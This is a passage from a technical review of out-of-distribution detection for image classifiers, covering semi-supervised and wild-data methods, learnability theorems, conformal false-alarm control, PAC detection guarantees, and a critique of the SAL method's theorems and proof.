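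*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reviews open-set methods from OpenMatch to CaliMatch (2025), which calibrates the classifier and the detector of unknowns together. It concludes that these methods also assume balanced classes and do poorly when the unlabelled data are imbalanced, as deployment data often are.

### Discovering new classes

Open-world semi-supervised learning groups unknown inputs instead of only rejecting them. ORCA, a 2021 method, assigns each unlabelled image either to a known class or to one of several new groups that it forms during training. If there are enough images of foxes, it may put them in their own group, but a person still has to name the group.

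Generalised category discovery has nearly the same aim, sorting an unlabelled collection into known and new classes. It is called "generalised" to distinguish it from an older task in which every unlabelled image comes from a new class. These methods look for classes among many examples, so they can do little with a single strange object, whereas a detector has to judge each input as it arrives.

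*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) proposes a middle course between rejecting unknowns and discovering classes. The method places an unknown input at the most suitable level of an existing hierarchy, so it could classify an unfamiliar breed of dog as "dog" instead of "unknown". It learns from a large, uncurated dataset containing both known and unknown classes.

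### Detection with few labels, and learning from positives alone

Two methods are even closer to unknown-aware learning because their main output is a detection score. STEP (2021) and AIOL ("adaptive in-out-aware learning") both use a small labelled set and a large unlabelled mixture. STEP learns its features by contrastive training, which brings altered versions of the same image together and pushes different images apart. *Topological Structure Learning for Weakly-Supervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) places STEP among methods that assume the test data come from the same mixture as the unlabelled data.

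AIOL, which Sun and Wang (2022) introduced in *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution Classes*, drops that assumption. It selects likely known and unknown inputs from the mixture and detects unknowns using the entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It also uses data augmentation to help with unknown classes that are missing from the mixture. Such missing classes made SAL's error rise about tenfold on CIFAR-10.

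Learning from positive and unlabelled data needs even less information about the known inputs. The learner has examples of one "positive" class and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. If every known input counts as positive, this is the problem of detecting unknowns in wild data, and the learner doesn't need labels for the individual known classes.

The mixture formula for wild data shows how such a learner can manage without labelled negatives. For any loss,

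average over unknown = [average over wild − (1 − π) · average over known] / π.

The right-hand side uses only data that the learner has, plus the mixing proportion π. The detector in the earlier example accepts 95% of known inputs, 90% of wild ones and, with π at 0.1, 45% of the unknowns. If π were wrongly estimated as 0.12, the formula would give 53% for the unknowns, and if it were estimated as 0.08, the formula would give 32.5%. Methods that use this formula therefore need a good estimate of π, which WOODS does not require.

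| Setting | Labels needed | Unlabelled data assumed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | A few per known class | Known classes only | A known class |
| Safe semi-supervised learning (DS3L) | A few per known class | Known and unknown classes | A known class, ideally no less accurate than with labels only |
| Open-set semi-supervised learning (OpenMatch) | A few per known class | Known and unknown classes | A known class or "unknown" |
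| Open-world semi-supervised learning (ORCA) | Some images of each known class | Known and new classes, with many images of each | A known class or a new group |
| Generalised category discovery | Some images of each known class | Known and new classes, with many images of each | A grouping of the whole collection |
| OOD detection with few labels (STEP, AIOL) | A few per known class | Known and unknown classes | A detection score |
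| Positive and unlabelled learning | Examples marked "known", without classes | Known and unknown inputs, usually with an estimate of π | "Known" or "unknown" |
| Wild-data methods (WOODS, SAL) | A fully labelled known set | Known and unknown classes | A known class and a detection score |

### Are wild-data methods semi-supervised?

Unknown-aware methods that train on wild data are semi-supervised in the broad sense that they learn from labelled and unlabelled data together. SAL also uses a form of pseudo-labelling twice, first with the predicted classes in its filter and then with the label "unknown" for its candidate outliers. The detector separates known from unknown inputs, and the labelled set contains only known examples while the wild data contain both.

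Oliver and colleagues define semi-supervised learning more narrowly, as using unlabelled data from the same distribution as the labelled data to make a more accurate prediction function, and note that new classes violate this definition. Their definition excludes wild-data methods, which also don't aim to improve classification. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, about 90% of SAL's wild mixture was known images, but SAL never trained its classifier to assign them to their classes.

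WOODS and SAL are best described as using supervised learning to train their classifiers and semi-supervised learning to train their detectors. The known images in the wild data could also improve the classifier. Open-set semi-supervised learning tries to use them this way, with mixed results so far.

### Comparing label budgets

Semi-supervised learning reduces the number of labels needed for known classes. Unknown-aware learning does not need labelled unknowns, but it usually assumes that every image in its training set of known classes has a label.

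With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Du and colleagues gave SAL 25,000 labelled images, or 250 per class, which is half of the available training images. Oliver and colleagues gave their semi-supervised classifiers 400 per class in their mismatch experiments, but this was only 8% of the available images of those classes, because CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100. He and colleagues went down to 20 labels per class. Very few labels can be enough when all the classes match. *RealMix* (2019) notes that MixMatch, another semi-supervised method, kept over 92% of the fully supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 times fewer labels, or about 250 in total.

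A fair test would give SAL and a semi-supervised method the same labelled images and the same unlabelled mixture, and report accuracy and FPR95 for several amounts of labelled data. It would be unfair to compare SAL's low FPR95 with the detection results of a method that had a fraction of its labels, or to claim that SAL needs less labelling because nobody labelled its unknowns.

SAL would probably work less well with few labelled inputs, because it uses them to set its filter threshold. A network can memorise a few hundred labelled images, which would make their gradients very small and the threshold very low. Many unlabelled known inputs would then exceed the threshold and become candidate outliers, similar to the over-rejection in *Diversify and Conquer*. But a large labelled set may not always be necessary. On iNaturalist19, a collection of plant and animal photographs, Wallin and colleagues'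 method matched its fully supervised counterpart with 20 labels per class.

Both fields also tend to leave out validation data when they count labels. Oliver and colleagues point out that many studies train on 1,000 labelled images of house numbers but tune their settings on about 7,000 more. They calculate that measuring a classifier's error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labelled validation images. WOODS's validation set included images labelled as unknown, and those labels should be counted too.

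## What can be guaranteed when no sample of the unknowns is available?

A detector can raise a false alarm on a known input or accept an unknown one. With enough known data, a developer can put a reliable limit on false alarms. Any limit on missed unknowns requires an assumption about where the unknowns fall, even with a better score or training method.

### Why known data limit only one of the errors

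Let A be the set of inputs that a detector accepts, P_in the distribution of known inputs and P_out the distribution of unknown ones. Then

false-alarm rate = 1 − P_in(A), and missed-unknown rate = P_out(A).

FPR95 is P_out(A), the fraction of unknown inputs a detector accepts, when the detector is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so that P_in(A) = 95%. A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on known inputs held back from training. These inputs can't be used to estimate the missed-unknown rate, because that rate depends on P_out and the known data are compatible with any P_out.

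In the worst case, a detector can miss every unknown. A useful detector must accept some region A that holds, say, 95% of the known data. If all the unknowns fall inside A, FPR95 is 100%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to softmax scores, energy, VOS and any future method, unless the detector rejects everything.

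A real detector can accept inputs from a new class even when they don't look exactly like known ones, because the region it accepts also contains inputs that belong to no known class, such as the "fooling" images in the OpenMax tests.

### No score works against every kind of unknown

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved a related result. For any detection score, there are distributions of unknown inputs on which the detector does no better than random guessing at any threshold. The proof requires only a mild condition, roughly that the score gives the same value to many different inputs, which is true of any single number computed from an image.

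Suppose, for example, that the known data follow a two-dimensional round Gaussian centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and that the score is their true density. The density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the detector that accepts 95% of known points accepts everything within a radius of 2.45. We can make an unknown by drawing a point from the same Gaussian and rotating it around the centre until it lies on the right half of the horizontal axis. The rotation changes neither its distance from the centre nor its score. Every threshold therefore rejects the same share of unknowns as of knowns, and AUROC is 50%, even though the unknowns all lie on a line where known points fall with probability zero. A different score could easily detect these unknowns, but it would miss others.

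A generative model trained to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images gives pictures of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures, so detection based on density is worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, and show that a model that generates good images can still make this error. Some researchers had concluded that house numbers really do lie in a high-density region of the CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinite samples. The true density there should therefore be zero, and a perfect model would separate the two sets completely.

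When known and unknown inputs overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly, even if it uses the exact distribution of the known inputs. A wrong density model can then do better than the true one if its errors happen to lower the density it assigns to the unknowns.

*GradPCA* (2025) contains a similar no-free-lunch theorem and, in response, redefines a known input as one that lies in the region the model can classify correctly. This definition is closer to what an operator cares about, but someone still has to find the edge of that region from a finite sample.

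### What "learnable" means

These results concern a fixed score. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a learning algorithm could do better as it received more known data. Their definition has three ingredients:

- a set of situations that the algorithm must be ready for, each consisting of a known distribution, an unknown distribution and a share of unknowns among the test inputs, here again written π
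- a set of detectors that the algorithm can choose from, such as all networks of a certain shape
- the risk, which is (1 − π) times the error on known inputs plus π times the error on unknown ones.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on labelled known data and given enough of it, can get as close as desired to the lowest risk possible within its set of detectors. The same rate of improvement must hold for every situation considered. Even when detection is learnable, some error may remain, because the best detector in the set may be poor.

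Overlap defeats learning even by this modest standard. Suppose that 20% of dog pictures are indistinguishable from pictures of wolves, that dogs are the only known class, and that all the unknowns are wolves of this kind. The detector can accept the ambiguous pictures or reject them:

| Share of unknowns (π) | Risk if it accepts them | Risk if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

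The better choice depends on π, but the algorithm receives only dogs and has to choose once. Plotted against π, the risk of any one detector is a straight line, while the lowest achievable risk bends where the better choice changes, so no single detector can achieve the lowest risk at every π. Fang and colleagues used this to derive a necessary condition for learnability. The condition fails whenever known and unknown inputs overlap and the available detectors include some with almost no error on known inputs and others with almost no error on unknown ones. If the list of situations contains every possible combination of distributions, detection is not learnable with any set of detectors that can give both answers.

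Learning to detect unknowns can be impossible even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap. Their second impossibility theorem uses the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a set of classifiers as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Although a finite VC dimension normally makes supervised learning possible, the theorem shows that it rules out learning to detect unknowns across all non-overlapping situations if two conditions hold. For each input, the set must contain a detector that rejects it, and there must be no limit on how many inputs a detector in the set can accept.

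### When learning is possible

Fang and colleagues also found restricted conditions under which detection is learnable:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** With ordinary fully connected networks, or with softmax or energy scores built on them, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping situations if and only if the input space is finite and the network is large enough.
- **Finitely many known distributions.** In a bounded input space, a single detector must come close to the lowest possible error on known inputs and, at the same time, on every unknown distribution that might accompany them.
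- **Full coverage.** Known and unknown data together fill the space with a density that is neither too high nor too low, and the set of detectors contains a perfect one for each situation. A region without known data must then contain unknowns.

The finite case covers digital images, because they have finitely many possible values. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so a guarantee that depends on covering them with examples has no practical value.

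The prospects for a guarantee are better when unknowns are far from the known data. If a minimum distance separates known from unknown inputs in a closed and bounded space, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible result as the amount of data grows. Near unknowns may overlap with known data, and Fang and colleagues left the theory of that case open.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility theorems for AUROC that correspond to those for risk. Switching from risk to AUROC, which depends on neither a threshold nor π, therefore does not avoid the impossibility results.

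Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. They let the amount of data needed depend on the situation, where Fang and colleagues had required one rate for all. Some of the negative results then become positive:

| Assumption | Learnable if the data needed can vary by situation | Learnable with one sample size for all situations |
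|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the spread of the known data has a known limit |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly the known or the unknown density can change | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on spread |
| No overlap, and a convex known region (without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
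| The same, and known data with a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

When there is a gap between known and unknown inputs, a simple detector accepts an input only if it lies within distance τ of a training example. The gap ensures that no unknown is that close, so the detector never misses one. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as training examples are added. The gap assumption therefore gives a guarantee on the missed-unknown rate, rather than on the false-alarm rate as is usual.

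But a developer has to know τ, and the balls may cover very little. If the known data filled a ball of radius 2τ in 100 dimensions, covering it would take at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) examples. Real data probably occupy far fewer dimensions, which would reduce the number of examples needed, but a developer can't determine the number of dimensions from the theorem.

Even assuming convexity can fail to prevent false alarms. Suppose 99% of the known data lies on the edge of a circle and the rest lies inside it. The natural detector accepts the polygon spanned by the training points. Almost every new point on the edge falls outside that polygon, so at least 99% of known inputs set off a false alarm.

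Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough to make detection learnable whenever a perfect detector exists. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. These detectors have a VC dimension of 1, but a finite sample of known numbers leaves infinitely many candidates for the number to reject. If a developer can assume only that known and unknown inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π), which is 25% when half the inputs are unknown.

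These negative results all concern the worst case in a set of possible situations, and real unknowns aren't chosen to defeat a detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. That seems right, and it is compatible with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee of good results but still allow a method to achieve them.

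### Controlling false alarms with conformal p-values

False alarms need much weaker assumptions. *Conformal* methods turn any detection score into a p-value by comparing a new input with a calibration set of known inputs that played no part in training. In the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed, n is the number of calibration inputs, s is the score and

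p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1).

To see why this works, suppose that x is known, and sort its score together with the n calibration scores. If all the inputs come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. Without ties, p(x) is that place divided by n + 1, so it is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The probability that p(x) is at or below a level t is therefore at most t. (Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.)

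With 99 calibration scores, the p-values are whole hundredths:

| Calibration scores at or below the new score | p-value | Decision at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Flag as unknown |
| 4 | 0.05 | Flag as unknown |
| 5 | 0.06 | Accept as known |
| 60 | 0.61 | Accept as known |

The detector flags a known input only if its score ranks among the lowest five of 100, which has a probability of exactly 5%. This result holds for any score, however complicated the network that computes it.

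The guarantee that a detector flags only 5% of known inputs holds even if its score is useless. If the score were a random number, the detector would also flag only 5% of the unknowns and miss the other 95%. A p-value of 0.05 means that 5% of known inputs would look at least as strange as the one being tested, not that the input has a 5% chance of being known.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has only one. Bates and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate for a particular set has an exact beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down. For 99 scores and a 5% level, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 40 gives a rate above 10%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues show how to adjust the p-values so that they are valid for,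 say, 90% of calibration sets. The adjustment raises the p-values, which makes unknowns harder to flag. With 1,000 calibration scores, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

An operator may care more about the share of flags that are false, which can be large when unknowns are rare. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this share at or below a target t on average. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most i × t/m, and flags the inputs up to that position. But the procedure needs a large calibration set when unknowns are rare. For 10,000 inputs and a target of 10% false flags, 99 calibration scores can't produce a p-value below 0.01, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 1,000. Flagging only ten would take at least 9,999 calibration scores.

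### What breaks the false-alarm guarantee

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new known input is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but fails under covariate shift. If a developer calibrates a car detector on daytime pictures, cars at night may score lower than nearly all the calibration pictures, and the detector could flag most of these cars as unknown at a nominal level of 5%. *ConfHit* (2026) points to extensions for covariate shift that reweight the calibration data to match the new conditions, so the developer must know or estimate how the conditions have changed.

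Reusing the training data also breaks the assumption, because a network usually gives higher scores to images it has memorised. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* faces the same problem because it uses calibration data to place its outliers during training, so it keeps a separate calibration set for the final p-values.

The guarantee also limits the false-alarm rate only across all known inputs taken together. If overturned cars make up 1% of known inputs, a detector can flag every overturned car and still keep its false-alarm rate below 5%.

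### What virtual outliers assume

Training against virtual outliers replaces the missing P_out with a distribution of the developer's choosing. Let p be the density of the known data and q the density of the virtual outliers. With equal weight on both, unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a binary classifier learns the probability

s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If q is the same everywhere, s rises and falls with p, so a threshold on s is a threshold on the density of known data. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made this connection by assuming that anomalies are "not concentrated". *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) shows the same equivalence for classifiers trained on synthetic anomalies. VOS and NPOS don't spread their outliers evenly, but they also assume that unknowns appear where known features are rare.

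A simple bound shows how strong the assumption must be. Suppose that the real unknowns are nowhere more than C times as dense as the virtual outliers. Then

missed-unknown rate ≤ C × share of virtual outliers accepted.

Let C be the largest ratio, anywhere in feature space, of the density of unknowns to the density of virtual outliers. If the detector accepts 1% of virtual outliers and C is 5, it misses at most 5% of the unknowns. If C is 100 or more, the bound allows it to miss all of them. Nobody can measure C without a sample of the unknowns. C is very large if the unknowns include wolves whose features fall in the middle of the dog cluster, where there are practically no virtual outliers.

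*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds synthetic anomalies to the training data and proves optimal convergence for neural network classifiers, a result it describes as the first theoretical guarantee for semi-supervised anomaly detection. This means that the classifier approaches the best one for the problem posed in training, but the proof can't show that later anomalies will fit that problem.

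*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* places its outliers at distances between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration data. It borrows this range from conformal methods but claims no statistical guarantee for this step. A separate calibration at the end can restore control of false alarms, but the rate of missed unknowns still depends on whether real unknowns differ from known data in the directions the method uses.

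Du writes that unknown-aware learning handles novel inputs "without explicit prior knowledge of those unknowns". The model needs no examples of unknowns, but choosing where to put the virtual outliers involves an implicit assumption about them.

A benchmark can test that claim for particular unknowns. If a detector accepts 540 of 10,000 randomly chosen texture pictures, its missed-unknown rate on pictures from that source is very probably below 6%. The result doesn't carry over to other sources. NPOS, for example, did well on textures but poorly on plants and animals. Averaging over several datasets doesn't solve the problem, because researchers chose those datasets rather than drawing them at random from the unknowns a system will meet. A benchmark score would give a guarantee only if the unknowns in deployment were exchangeable with those in the benchmark, and an operator can't check that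 without collecting some unknowns from deployment.

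## What can be guaranteed when unlabelled data contain the unknowns?

Known data alone can't guarantee a limit on the rate of missed unknowns. Wild data are an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs, so an operator can compare them with the known data and attribute the difference to unknowns. The resulting guarantees apply to later unknowns only if those unknowns come from the same source as the ones in the mixture. Most also require the known inputs in the mixture to resemble the labelled ones.

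### Ranking by a density ratio

Blanchard, Lee and Scott set out the basic argument in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010). Let p_in, p_out and p_wild be the densities of the known, unknown and wild data. The mixture formula gives p_wild = (1 − π) p_in + π p_out, and dividing by p_in gives

p_wild/p_in = (1 − π) + π · p_out/p_in.

The ratio on the right measures how much more typical an input is of the unknowns than of the known data, but estimating it directly would require a separate sample of unknowns. The ratio on the left can be estimated from the known and wild data alone. As long as π is above zero, the left ratio increases with the right one, so both rank all inputs in the same order.

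Suppose π is 0.1 and an input has p_in = 0.2 and p_out = 0.6. Then p_out/p_in is 3, p_wild is 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24, and p_wild/p_in is 1.2. The ratio p_wild/p_in is 0.9 for an input that never occurs among the unknowns, and 1 for an input that is equally typical of both groups.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a threshold on p_out/p_in misses the fewest unknowns possible at any given false-alarm rate. A threshold on p_wild/p_in does the same, and the developer doesn't have to know π. The developer can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to separate labelled known inputs from wild ones. Under the same ideal conditions as for virtual outliers, the classifier learns the probability p_in/(p_in + p_wild), which falls as the ratio rises. Treating every wild input as unknown during training doesn't change the ideal ranking.

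With finite data, rare unknowns are hard to detect. In the example, the unknowns raise the ratio from 0.9 to 1.2, but if π were 0.01, they would raise it only from 0.99 to 1.02. A small estimation error could hide that difference.

The best possible ranking may also be poor. If the unknowns have the same distribution as the known data, both ratios equal 1 everywhere and no ranking beats chance. Under covariate shift, known inputs such as cars at night can have p_in near zero and much higher p_wild, so they rank among the most unknown inputs.

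### Why the data cannot settle π

A ranking doesn't tell the operator how many unknowns a given threshold misses. Working that out requires π, which the data do not determine. Suppose dogs are the only known class and the wild data consist of 90% dogs and 10% foxes. A mixture with 20% unknowns, half of them foxes and half wolves that look exactly like dogs, would produce the same data. In general, for any π′ between π and 1, the density

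[p_wild − (1 − π′) p_in] / π′

describes a possible population of unknowns that would explain the data equally well.

The data can therefore put a lower limit on π but not an upper one. The smallest value that fits the data is 1 minus the lowest value of p_wild/p_in, or 0.1 in the fox example. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the unknown distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the known one, which makes this smallest value the true one. Nobody can test that assumption with unlabelled data.

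### A threshold with a guaranteed detection rate

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) use outside knowledge to set π or an upper bound on it. In their main example, a classifier identifies insects in freshwater samples, and scientists can estimate from experience what share of the insects will belong to new species. The goal is to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the insects from new species, and a scientist checks each alarm.

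The method works with any detection score trained on known data:

1. Score the known inputs and the wild inputs.
2. For each possible threshold, measure the share a of known inputs and the share w of wild inputs that the detector would accept.
3. Calculate the share of unknown inputs it would accept, u = [w − (1 − π)a] / π.
4. Among the thresholds where u is at most a chosen limit q, pick the one that accepts the most known inputs.

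Step 3 uses the same formula as learning from positive and unlabelled data. The last two columns of this invented example show how strongly the result depends on π. The true value is 0.1, and q is 5%.

| Known accepted | Wild accepted | False alarms | Unknowns accepted, calculated with π = 0.10 | Unknowns accepted, calculated with π = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91.10% | 1% | 20% | 27% |
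| 95% | 86.50% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 88% | 79.70% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| 45% | 40.55% | 55% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

With the correct π, the method picks the third threshold and has a false-alarm rate of 12%. With π set to 0.11, only the fourth threshold meets the limit, and the rate rises to 55%.

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The guarantee has a margin ε for sampling error and a probability δ of failing altogether. If the known and wild samples each contain n inputs and

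n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold misses at most a share q + ε of future unknowns. The proof uses a standard inequality that limits the sampling error in a and w at all thresholds at once. Dividing by π in step 3 magnifies that error, so the required sample size grows roughly as 1/π².

Suppose q, ε and δ are all 5%. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the method detects at least 90% of unknowns, the theorem requires about 7,900 inputs in each sample when π is 0.5, 315,000 when π is 0.1, and 35 million when π is 0.01.

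These numbers are pessimistic. One test on synthetic data used π = 0.1, a target detection rate of 98% and 10,000 inputs per sample. In 95 of 100 runs, the method achieved a detection rate that the theorem would guarantee only with about 862,000 inputs. Small samples did cause failures, however. When π was 0.01 and each sample had 100 inputs, so that a wild sample contained about one unknown, the method detected only 71% of unknowns on average. With 10,000 inputs per sample, it detected 93%.

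The detection guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, but the false-alarm rate does. On six standard datasets with a target detection rate of 95%, Liu and colleagues measured false-alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9%. Rates were higher on two image datasets, especially handwritten digits.

### The price of an upper bound on π

If the operator has only an upper bound π′ on the true proportion π, the guarantee still holds as long as the score is "admissible", meaning that at every threshold the detector accepts at least as large a share of known inputs as of wild ones. However, overstating π causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated it by at most 0.01, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 points.

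A short calculation shows why the cost can be so high. If the true π is 0.10 and the operator uses 0.11, the method behaves as if one in eleven unknowns looked exactly like a known input. To miss at most 5% of this imagined group, it can accept at most 55% of known inputs, because 55%/11 = 5%. Even a score that separated known from unknown inputs perfectly would then produce false alarms on 45% of known inputs. In general, when π′ is above π,

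false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − qπ′/(π′ − π).

The result depends on the relative error in π. Overstating a π of 0.01 as 0.011 causes as many false alarms as overstating 0.10 as 0.11. Setting π too low avoids these false alarms but loses the guarantee. The method is therefore most practical when someone can measure π accurately, for example by labelling a random sample of the wild data.

Liu and colleagues describe estimating a tight upper bound on π as an open problem that they believe can be solved. The example of foxes and wolves shows that any solution requires an assumption about the unknowns.

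The guarantee still holds if the share of unknowns changes after training, because the threshold depends on the distribution of unknowns and not on how common they are. That distribution must stay the same, however. Liu and colleagues say that their kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who could choose unknowns that the detector accepts.

### SAL's three theorems

SAL, which filters wild data by their gradients and then trains a detector on the candidate outliers, doesn't require the operator to supply π. Du and colleagues support it with three theorems, which use these quantities:

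- n and m are the numbers of labelled known inputs and wild inputs.
- d and d′ are the numbers of parameters in the classifier and in the final detector.
- R* is the optimal known-data risk, the lowest expected classification loss on the known distribution that any allowed parameter setting can achieve.
- β₁ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters change.
- ζ is a lower limit on the gap between the average gradients of known and wild data, both computed with predicted labels. The gap must exceed ζ for every classifier whose known-data risk is below some level γ, which is itself above R*.
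- T is the filter's threshold, and M′ is an upper limit on the filter score.
- η is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof is free to choose, provided that (1 − η)²ζ² is greater than 8β₁R*.

These combine into Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8β₁R*, which is large when the gap is wide and the known classes are easy to learn.

The first theorem limits the filter's two errors. With probability at least 0.9, given enough data and a threshold below 0.9M′,

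known inputs flagged ≤ 8β₁R*/T + O((1/T)√(d/n)) + O((1/T)√(d/((1 − π)m))),

unknown inputs missed ≤ δ(T) + O(√(d/(π²n))) + O(√(max(d, Δ²/π²)/(π²(1 − π)m))),

where δ(T) = max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M′).

O(·) means a term of the given size, up to a constant factor. These terms shrink as the samples grow, which leaves δ(T) as the main error for unknowns. If π is 0.1, Δ is 0.08 and T/M′ is 0.2, then δ(T) is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. With unlimited data, the filter would miss at most a quarter of the unknowns.

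The second theorem gives conditions under which the main error is small. If Δ is at least (1 − ε)π, then δ(T) is at most ε/(1 − T/M′). And if

ζ ≥ 2.011√(8β₁R*) + 1.011√π,

then some choice of η makes Δ larger than π, and the main error is zero.

The third theorem covers the final detector. Its risk is the expected loss on known inputs plus the expected loss on unknown ones. Let L be the largest possible value of either loss. With probability at least 0.89, and under somewhat stricter conditions on T and the sample sizes, the detector's risk exceeds that of the best available detector by at most

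3.5L · δ(T)/(1 − δ(T)) + 9(1 − π)Lβ₁R* / (π(1 − δ(T))T),

plus sampling terms that depend on d and d′. With δ(T) at 0.25, the first part alone is 1.17L. The risk can never exceed 2L, so the bound is informative only when the filter's main error is much smaller. If δ(T) were 0.05, the first part would be 0.18L.

### Do SAL's conditions hold?

Du and colleagues checked the gap condition with CIFAR-100 as the known data and Textures as the unknown. They dropped the term containing R*, reasoning that the optimal risk can be close to zero in networks with very many parameters, which left the requirement ζ ≥ 1.011√π. At π = 0.5, for example, they report a gap of 2.49, where the requirement is 0.71, and conclude that the condition holds easily in practice.

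A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, but that isn't enough to justify dropping the term, because R* is an expected loss over the whole known distribution, including images the network has never seen. The classifiers in these experiments were about 74% to 76% accurate on new CIFAR-100 images. That doesn't prove R* is large, since a better setting of the same network might exist, but it gives no reason to treat R* as zero. If some images are too blurred for their class to be determined, R* must be above zero for any network.

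The condition also depends on β₁, which multiplies R*. At π = 0.5, the measured gap satisfies the full condition only if β₁R* is below about 0.097. Even if β₁ were 1, the best classifier would need an average loss below 0.097, equivalent to always giving the correct class a probability of about 91%. If β₁ were larger, the loss would have to be even lower.

Another result from the same experiments suggests that R* may not be negligible. With Textures as the unknown, the filter missed 17% of unknowns on CIFAR-10 and 30% on CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-100 being harder to classify, which is a reason to keep the risk term when checking the condition on CIFAR-100.

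The definition of ζ also requires a gap for every classifier with a low enough risk. Measuring the gap of one trained network can't establish this, because other parameter settings with low risk might have a smaller gap.

The sample sizes are a more serious problem. The classifier is a Wide ResNet with about 2.2 million parameters, trained on 25,000 labelled images. At π = 0.1, the term √(d/(π²n)) is about 94 before it is multiplied by its unknown constant. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information. The term would still be about 7 if d counted only the 12,800 weights between the last hidden layer and the 100 class outputs. With all the parameters and a constant of 1, reducing the term to 0.1 would take 22 billion labelled images.

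More data would not raise the stated success probability of 0.9, because Du and colleagues fix the failure probabilities of the individual proof steps at values that add up to 0.1. Choosing smaller values could give higher confidence but would make the sampling terms larger. Liu and colleagues leave this choice to the user.

The theorems also assume a smooth loss and a classifier that minimises the training loss exactly. Du and colleagues justify smoothness for networks with smooth activation functions, but a standard Wide ResNet uses ReLU, which is not smooth at zero.

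### A missing division in the proof

The proof of the first theorem appears to contain an error that affects δ(T). The proof begins by showing that the filter scores of the unknowns average at least about Δ/π. It supports this with a result, which Du repeats in his thesis, that the average score over all wild inputs is above 0.98η²ζ².

The proof then turns this average into a share of unknowns above the threshold. For scores between 0 and M′ with average A, that share is at least

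(A/M′ − T/M′) / (1 − T/M′).

The printed version divides the scores by M′ but then has A where it should have A/M′. The formula for δ(T) therefore follows from the proof only if M′ is at most 1. With the division restored, Δ/π becomes Δ/(πM′). If M′ were 10 in the example above, the main error would be (1 − 0.08)/0.8 = 1.15, which is above 1 and so sets no limit.

M′ has to be above 1 in the cases that matter most. Because most wild inputs are known, the gap between known and wild gradients is only π times the gap between known and unknown ones. So, by the definition of M′, ζ is at most π√(2M′). With the gap condition, this means M′ must be at least 0.51/π, or about 5 when π is 0.1. Under the corrected formula, the main error at that π is at least about 80%.

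A sharper proof might give a better bound, and the correction doesn't affect SAL's measured performance. But the theorems don't explain that performance, and the evidence for the final detector's accuracy is experimental. According to the reported check, the main error should be zero at every π, yet the filter missed 20% to 37% of the Textures images.

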